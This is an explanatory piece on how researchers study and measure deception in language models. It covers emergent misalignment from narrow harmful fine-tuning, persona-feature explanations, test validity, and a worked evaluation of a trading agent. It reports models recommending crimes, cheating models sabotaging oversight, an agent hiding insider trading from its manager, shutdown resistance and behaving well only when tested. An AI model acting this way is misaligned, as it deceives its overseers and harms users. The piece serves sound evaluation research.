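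Training could also have the opposite effect, by weakening each habit separately or removing only the cases that graders notice. If graders catch false promises but miss omissions, the two could end up sharing less of the network than before. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model and penalize the same behaviours in each, but group them as "deceptive" in one copy and arbitrarily in another. If the behaviours came to share more of the network only in the first copy, that would support the argument. But the penalties would have to depend on the grouping, since a label that never affects training can't change the network.

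Some indirect evidence suggests that later training can create new representations. Marks and colleagues cite studies that found a small number of features, under 1% in one study, specific to models with this training. Many of these features relate to behaviours that developers train for, such as refusing requests or responding to false information.

The way people classify AI behavior can also affect models, because models learn from what people write about them. When researchers started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", the model continued with "making paperclips". This is a stock example from stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that Claude's later training encouraged such a goal. They also cite an experiment in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the resulting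 assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better. Widely read accounts of how AI models deceive their testers could teach later models what a deceptive AI is supposed to do.

This second route is closer to Hacking's idea because the model is exposed to the descriptions themselves. In the first route, the network doesn't have to represent the graders' label.

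### Bad code and bad characters

Models can also group behaviours in ways that people don't expect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

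In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with other kinds of bad advice. They trained copies of GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers in the same fields did not become misaligned. Wang and colleagues point out that people use different concepts for the training, such as "producing insecure code", and for its result, "being generally evil".

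To find out what connected the two, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after the harmful training, chose the 1,000 entries whose activity had increased most, and steered the model with each. They named the entry with the strongest effect on misalignment "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

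If the toxic-persona explanation is right, the network uses human categories, though not the ones on the evaluation lists. It seems to group insecure code, bad medical advice and praise for dictators together as things a certain kind of character would produce. A list organized by skill would put them under different headings.

"Misaligned persona" isn't a single category either. Of the ten entries that best controlled misalignment, several concerned sarcasm or satire. The toxic-persona entry led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not more factual errors, while an entry for satire could produce factual errors. Wang and colleagues separately trained models to cheat on programming problems. These models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, yet scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, which measures open malice.

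OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examined the entries whose activity had fallen most. The strongest was most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Restoring its activity brought every misaligned model's score below 1%. But suppressing the helpful entries often did little to make the original model misaligned, so losing the usual character apparently isn't enough to produce a malicious one.

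### How well does the persona explanation hold up?

Researchers have since found similar features in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open models. Harmful training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and steering a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

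Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before the harmful training. Nadaf ran the same text through a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Nadaf used the differences in activations to identify a persona subspace, then removed or added it.

| Condition | Misaligned answers |
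|---|---|
| Training on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Same training, with the persona subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Same training, with a random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No training on bad advice, with the persona subspace added strongly | 45.4% |

This is weaker evidence than it looks that the subspace is both necessary and sufficient, because removing it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. The experiment therefore can't show that the subspace causes a model trained on bad advice in one subject to become misaligned in others. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only 36% of the misalignment.

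Nadaf also failed to reproduce the most important comparison in the original work. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, while models trained on the same code presented as educational material did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The persona explanation depends heavily on this comparison, because the code is the same and only what it implies about the speaker differs. The effect may be weak in a model of this size, but the result is still a reason for caution about that explanation.

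Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a rival explanation. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After harmful training, prompts closer to the training data produced more evil answers. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure uses the best layer for each combination, but the pattern appeared in many layers.

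The format of the examples mattered too. Changing it, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. The direction associated with misalignment also varied with the training data. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost at right angles (cosine similarity −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

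Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. When they instructed a model to play an evil character, its answers were no less evil on prompts far from the training data. This counts against the idea that harmful training switches a model completely to one evil character. It is weaker evidence against the view that training makes several bad characters more likely, since which one appears could depend on the prompt. Distance from the training data predicts where misalignment will appear, but it doesn't explain why the answers are malicious rather than merely wrong.

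Harmful training might instead damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test to distinguish this from a shift towards bad characters. Researchers would train a model on harmful examples while preserving how it answers questionnaires in different roles. If the Assistant still became malicious, that change would not require the other roles to break down first.

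Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that superficial features of the data strongly affected it. They trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Under these conditions, 40 safe examples seemed enough to repair the model, which then resisted further harmful training. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid repair largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Earlier researchers had linked abrupt changes in the weights to misalignment, but these changes did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

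The broad effect of narrow training is therefore well established, but its size depends on the data, and the persona explanation is probably incomplete. Whichever explanation is right, developers and evaluators can't assume that a model's other test results still hold after it is retrained to give bad advice about cars, even though nothing in the training mentioned deception or crime.

### Deception without a deceptive character

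Even a complete description of the Assistant might not account for everything a model does. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when asked about the Olympics. In the second case, no character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer, but the user still gets a false impression of what information the model contains.

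A detector that looks for a deceptive persona would miss the switch. If the network still represents the right answer while playing Bob, a detector that compares that representation with the answer given might catch it. In some tests of false denials, a signal based on the network's knowledge detected lies better than directions based on deceptive characters.

There is also some evidence that the Assistant's preferences affect text outside its own replies. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant the Assistant would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, the pretrained network behind it usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

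Marks and colleagues leave open whether the character's preferences carried over into the rest of the text or the network acquired preferences of its own. They are also unsure whether personas will remain as good a guide when developers do much more training after pretraining.

### What does the debate about AI minds imply about capabilities?

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, desires or any other mental states. Evaluators measuring capabilities can mostly set aside the parts of this debate about consciousness and moral status, because a chatbot can talk a customer out of a refund whether or not it has experiences. The parts about how to explain and predict what a model does matter more to them.

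Shevlin compares three views. On the first, models are mindless machines, so psychological words are wrong for them. One common argument for this view is that a model only predicts the next token. Shevlin replies that a system can have more than one correct description. Nerve cells can explain why someone walked to the kitchen, and it can still be true that she went because she was hungry. The view is also no reason to worry less about what models can do, since a machine without a mind can still produce a convincing lie.

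The second view treats psychological words as a useful fiction, as in role play. Shevlin's main objection is that an actor's real intentions explain why a character behaves consistently. If there is no actor, something else has to explain why a model can pursue a goal, take in new information and cooperate with other agents. Role play matters to an evaluator mainly because it limits what a test result predicts. A model that lies while playing a spy in a story can compose a lie, but it may not lie to a customer.

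On the third view, which Shevlin finds the most promising, models can have something like beliefs and desires, to a degree. He distinguishes "shallow" concepts, which depend mainly on what a system does, from "deep" ones, which also depend on how it does it. Some people who have no mental images can still work out what an object would look like when rotated. Psychologists say these people do this without mental imagery, rather than with another kind of it, so mental imagery is a deep concept, while belief may be shallower.

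For Shevlin, whether a model is deceiving or manipulating others depends on stable patterns in its behaviour across contexts. On this view, both concepts are fairly shallow, close to what Dennett called real patterns. The AI agents whose success at deceiving other agents changed with the setting would be doubtful cases of deceit.

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two quick arguments for dismissing mental states in models. The first is that a model's training history explains its behaviour better than mental states do. The second is that a model with a real ability should succeed wherever that ability is sufficient, so surprising failures, such as those on Ullman's altered theory-of-mind stories, show that it lacks the ability.

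Grzankowski and colleagues accept that failures can be evidence that a model lacks an ability, but a model may have an ability and not show it. A model may miscount the letters in "strawberry" because it receives the word as a few tokens, not as separate letters. People make systematic mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's. A low score on a deception test is therefore weak evidence that a model can't deceive, unless the evaluator has ruled out other reasons for the failure. But anyone who blames a failure on something other than ability should be able to say what would prevent the failure. If tokens are the problem, for example, the model should count better when spaces separate the letters.

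In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that a mind with beliefs and desires would need both internal representations and robust dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions for the first under several philosophical theories, but find the evidence for the second inconclusive. Evaluators need evidence of both, because a model may represent what someone will do and still fail to use that information, as Llama-2-70B did in rock, paper, scissors.

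Before evaluators can test a disposition, they also have to decide what has it. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity, if any, is a mind, and consider three candidates the strongest: the model as it runs in one conversation, a persona within that conversation, and a persona that recurs across conversations with the same model. The choice also affects how widely a test result applies. If a tendency to deceive belongs to a recurring persona such as the Assistant, testers can sample many of its conversations and expect the result to hold for others. If it belongs to the model in a single conversation, honesty in one conversation may be a poor guide to another in which the model has been playing a con artist.

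## How should evaluations be built if the categories hold only in part?

Even if nothing in the network corresponds to a word such as "deception", an evaluator can still count how often a model misleads people and compare the count with last year's model. But concluding that a model won't deceive people in ways nobody has tested usually requires the tested and untested behaviour to have a common cause. So does assuming that a fix for one kind of deception will fix the others.

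As an invented example, suppose deception takes six forms. After testing all six, an evaluator puts the chance of an undetected problem at 5% for each. If one mechanism governs all of them, so that they are either all faulty or all fine, the chance of at least one problem is also 5%. If they are independent, it is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26$$

To get the 26% back down to 5%, the evaluator would have to reduce the chance for each form to about 0.85%, which takes far more testing. The assumption matters even more if the evaluator has tested only one form, because the result would cover the other five if all six share a mechanism but provide no evidence about them if the mechanisms are independent. Real models are probably somewhere between these two cases, since detectors trained on one kind of deception detect some other kinds and miss the rest.

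### What makes a test valid?

Freiesleben compares psychologists' three main accounts of construct validity in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026). Each account requires something different of an evaluator studying deception.

| Account | A deception test is valid if | The evaluator has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (Denny Borsboom) | Deceptiveness exists in the model, and differences in it cause differences in scores | A mechanism behind the scores |
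| Nomological (Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl) | Scores relate to other scores as a theory of deception predicts | The expected correlations, and no unexpected ones |
| Inferential (Samuel Messick and Michael Kane) | The evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from the scores | Support for each assumption behind the conclusion |

Freiesleben thinks the causal account requires too much for now, because researchers have found mechanisms only for fairly narrow capabilities or concepts, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. He prefers the nomological account. A nomological network is a set of stated relations between a capability, the tasks that make it up, and other capabilities. The network gives the capability's name its meaning, so researchers don't have to find a matching part inside the model.

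His worked example is reasoning. The researcher first writes down the network of expected relations, using a standard theory of human abilities. For instance, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. The researcher then builds a benchmark for each task that makes up reasoning, such as continuing a number sequence, and checks that independently built benchmarks for the same task agree. Finally, the researcher combines the results into a reasoning score and compares many models to see whether the expected relations hold. This is much easier with models than with people, who can't sit hundreds of tests.

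When the expected relations don't hold, either the tests are poor or the human theory doesn't fit models. For example, some studies suggest that language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, two abilities that the human theory links. Freiesleben would usually suspect the tests first, because benchmark design is still immature. Revising the network of expected relations instead would change what "deception" means, so a developer who found unwelcome correlations could keep redefining it until they disappeared. Publishing the network before running the tests would make this harder.

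Freiesleben recommends starting from human psychology, partly because people will interpret words like "deception" as they do when describing other people. A network for deception based on human psychology would probably include a link to theory of mind. That link is a reasonable hypothesis for AI models, but it is one of the things that most needs to be tested rather than assumed.

### Checking the conclusion instead of the test

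*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) develops the inferential account for machine learning. A benchmark score supports a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions. The evaluator therefore states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions it needs, collects evidence for and against each, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

One of their cases is ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing what is in a photograph. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the same method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet is therefore good evidence of which model is better, but poor evidence of how often either will be wrong on other photographs. Safety evaluators need the second kind of evidence, because knowing which of two models deceives less doesn't tell them whether either deceives rarely enough.

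Another case, the Fragile Families Challenge, resembles a failed attempt to elicit a dangerous capability. In it, 160 teams used a long-running survey of American families to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These low scores may reflect limits in the data rather than show that lives are inherently unpredictable. The data covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 pieces of information on each, and later interviews turned up causes that the survey had missed. For example, one girl had done better at school than predicted because of support from outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that predictions from the data typically available are likely to be poor.

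If testers can't get a model to deceive anyone convincingly, a better prompt, more tools or some extra training might still bring the capability out.

Freiesleben objects that the inferential account does little to help work out what a complex capability is. This may be tolerable for a release decision, because a developer needs to know whether a particular use is safe enough, which can be easier to establish than what deception is. The accounts are also compatible, since Freiesleben and Zezulka allow a nomological network to supply some of the assumptions.

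### Rating tasks by what they demand

Another option is to ignore benchmark names and rate each question separately. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe a way to do this, called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences, and modelling other minds. The ratings run from 0 to 5 or more. The false-belief story about Sally and Anne might get a 4 for modelling minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. *Nature* published the method on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

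A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. Suppose a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is 2. Unlike a factor analysis, this method uses only the model's own results, so adding other models to the comparison doesn't change its scores.

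The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from the ratings which questions each of 15 models would get right. Its average AUC was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. A Llama model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports an accuracy of about 88% for models such as GPT-4o. This matches GPT-4o's AUC on familiar tasks, so the figure may be an AUC rather than the share of correct predictions.

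These are unusually direct tests of projection, and the same ratings can also show when a benchmark's label is misleading. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that the designers of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with those the questions actually measured. The overlap was at most 40%, and nine benchmarks had none. A benchmark can do badly on this check because its questions require the wrong abilities or because they cover too narrow a range of difficulty.

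ADeLe can't yet replace a deception test. It has no scale for deception or persuasion, and only about 300 of its questions bear on its results for modelling minds. Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predict about as well as the full set, so accurate predictions don't show that the 18 scales measure separate abilities. The ADeLe Team accepts that the initial choice of categories matters fairly little, provided researchers check what the categories predict. By that standard, a deception scale could be added if it helped predict results.

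An ability profile also doesn't cover a model's propensities, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) addresses. A model might try to prevent its own shutdown without knowing the right commands, or it might know the commands but never use them unless told to.

### Behaviour first, then mechanisms

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026), Friedman and Duede argue that researchers match internal states to mental terms too early. Researchers typically list what a belief should do, such as being mostly accurate and guiding behaviour, and then look for something in the activations that does it. But other states can meet the same criteria. For example, a climber who believes a rope is sound may still treat it as frayed because the drop is long. Philosophers call this acceptance. It guides what she does, as a belief would, but she would stop treating the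 rope as frayed if the drop were short. Only her behaviour in different situations distinguishes acceptance from belief.

A lie detector trained in one setting might be detecting what the model merely accepts in that setting rather than what it believes. If the model's answers change with the evidence but not with the stakes, belief is the better explanation.

Friedman and Duede suggest varying four things: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and what has already happened in the conversation. They cite an experiment in which models gave their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics, then made related choices, such as between disposable and reusable cutlery. Both the stated views and the choices shifted after the models had debated or read about such issues, which a test at the start of a conversation would not have detected.

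Friedman and Duede also want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. They accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and consider this a healthy limit on what researchers claim. But it is a problem for evaluators, because a model in use will soon meet a context that nobody tested. They also raise the possibility that a model that recognizes tests could behave well in all of them. In both situations, evidence from the activations could provide information that more behavioural testing can't. Researchers can use behaviour to choose which cases to compare, then intervene on the activations to test whether those cases share a mechanism.

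### When should researchers say that a model deceives?

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticize research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, they compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe famously signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs.

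Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in AI research, including reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. They also object to mentalistic language. In one experiment, a model playing an assistant at a fictional carmaker wrote favourable comments about the company on request. When later asked in an audit about unethical requests, the model didn't mention this one, and the researchers called that spontaneous deception. But the model may not have considered the request unethical. Summerfield and colleagues would call a model deceptive only if it misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts.

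They also point out that the story used in a test can make a model's behavior seem more threatening. Suppose a model is instructed to recommend one dessert but has information that another is better. Nobody worries if it wavers between the two. Wavering between finishing a task and obeying a shutdown command sounds like a threat, even though the model may be doing much the same thing.

Researchers who defend mentalistic language accept much of the criticism of methods. But they argue that strategic deception means trying to make someone believe what the deceiver doesn't, so a description without mental terms would leave out the deception. On role play, Summerfield and colleagues argue that an actor can play a gangster convincingly without having criminal desires. The defenders answer that the character does have them, and that most users interact with a model's default character. They also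 think controls matter less when the aim is to refute a claim such as "this model always follows its rules", since one clear violation is enough.

The last reply is right, but only for that aim, because one violation is almost no evidence of how often others will occur. The reply about characters is only as strong as the evidence that the character behaves consistently.

Researchers can also be too reluctant to use mental terms. Gilestro, a neurobiologist, describes a "mimicry trap", in which people accept that an animal or machine has done something impressive but then dismiss it as imitation. He finds the same pattern in how the poet Phillis Wheatley was received in the eighteenth century. To avoid both errors, an evaluator can decide before the experiment which results would be evidence of deception and which would support a simpler explanation.

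### The case for keeping the everyday words

Regulators and the public understand "deception" and "manipulation" and use these words to describe harms. A customer who loses money to a chatbot's false promise has been deceived, whatever happened inside the model. A report on "factor 3" would be hard to act on. Replacement categories may also be no more valid, since the factors found in one set of models often fail to reappear in the next. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that people use general-purpose models for more tasks than anyone can test, so users need fairly general descriptions of these models.

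Readers tend to infer too much from a familiar word such as "deception". A headline that a model "passed its deception test" sounds like a judgement of the model's character. Evaluators can still use the word to name the harm, but state the result in terms of the behaviour they tested, for example "no false claims of completed work in 300 office tasks".

### A deception evaluation from start to finish

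In one well-known test, a model managed a share portfolio. Its manager wrote that the company was in trouble, and a colleague passed on an illegal insider tip. The model sometimes traded on the tip and hid this from the manager. It wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't admit to using insider information. The researchers treated the result as proof that such behaviour can occur, without estimating how often it would. Suppose a bank wants to know whether it can use a similar agent.

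An evaluation should aim to support a narrow claim, such as "when the agent has traded on a tip, it hides this from its manager in fewer than 1% of reports", because "the agent doesn't deceive" is too broad to support. The evaluator should list the ways of hiding it, such as denying the tip, inventing another reason for the trade, leaving the tip out, or mentioning it misleadingly. Each should be counted separately, because nobody knows whether they share a mechanism.

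The evaluator also has to check whether the agent, in a fresh conversation with the same records, can say that the tip was inside information and that trading on it was forbidden. If it can't, its report may still mislead the manager, but ignorance explains the omission better than deception does. Ratings like ADeLe's would help. If the agent leaves out the tip mainly in scenarios rated as demanding a lot of legal knowledge, it may not have recognized the problem.

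A control condition can test whether the agent leaves out the tip in order to hide it. The records and the trade stay the same, but the manager has already mentioned the tip, so the agent has nothing to hide. Suppose the agent leaves the tip out of 30% of reports in the original condition. If it also does so in 27% of the control reports, it probably just writes short reports. If it does so in only 4%, having something to hide seems to affect what it reports.

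Next, the evaluator instructs the agent to hide the tip as well as it can. An agent that hides it convincingly when instructed, but rarely does so unprompted, has the capability and a low propensity. The bank would then worry about anything that could raise the propensity, such as new instructions or a long conversation with a dishonest trader.

To test whether an agent's honesty carries over to new settings, an evaluator could prepare three versions each of the standing instructions, the manager's request, the available tools and the preceding conversation. That makes 81 combinations. The evaluator tests 54 of them, uses the results to predict how often the agent will conceal information in the other 27, and then runs those too. If the predictions are poor, the agent's honesty isn't stable enough to support conclusions about new settings.

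A small nomological network, a set of predictions about which measures should correlate and which should not, would show whether the result extends beyond trading. If it does, models that hide a tip more often should also hide a failed refund more often, even after controlling for general capability. Hiding a tip should correlate only weakly with how well a model writes a story about a swindler.

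Suppose the agent then trades on a tip in 300 scenarios drawn at random from the bank's expected use, and never denies the tip afterwards. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate of denial is below about 1% in scenarios of that kind. If tests for the other three forms of concealment give the same result and the errors are independent, the evaluator can be only about 81% confident that all four rates are below about 1%.

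Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one hidden trade could do and on what other safeguards the bank has. The bank could, for example, automatically compare every trade with the messages the agent received before it. This would reveal an unreported tip, however the agent had hidden it.
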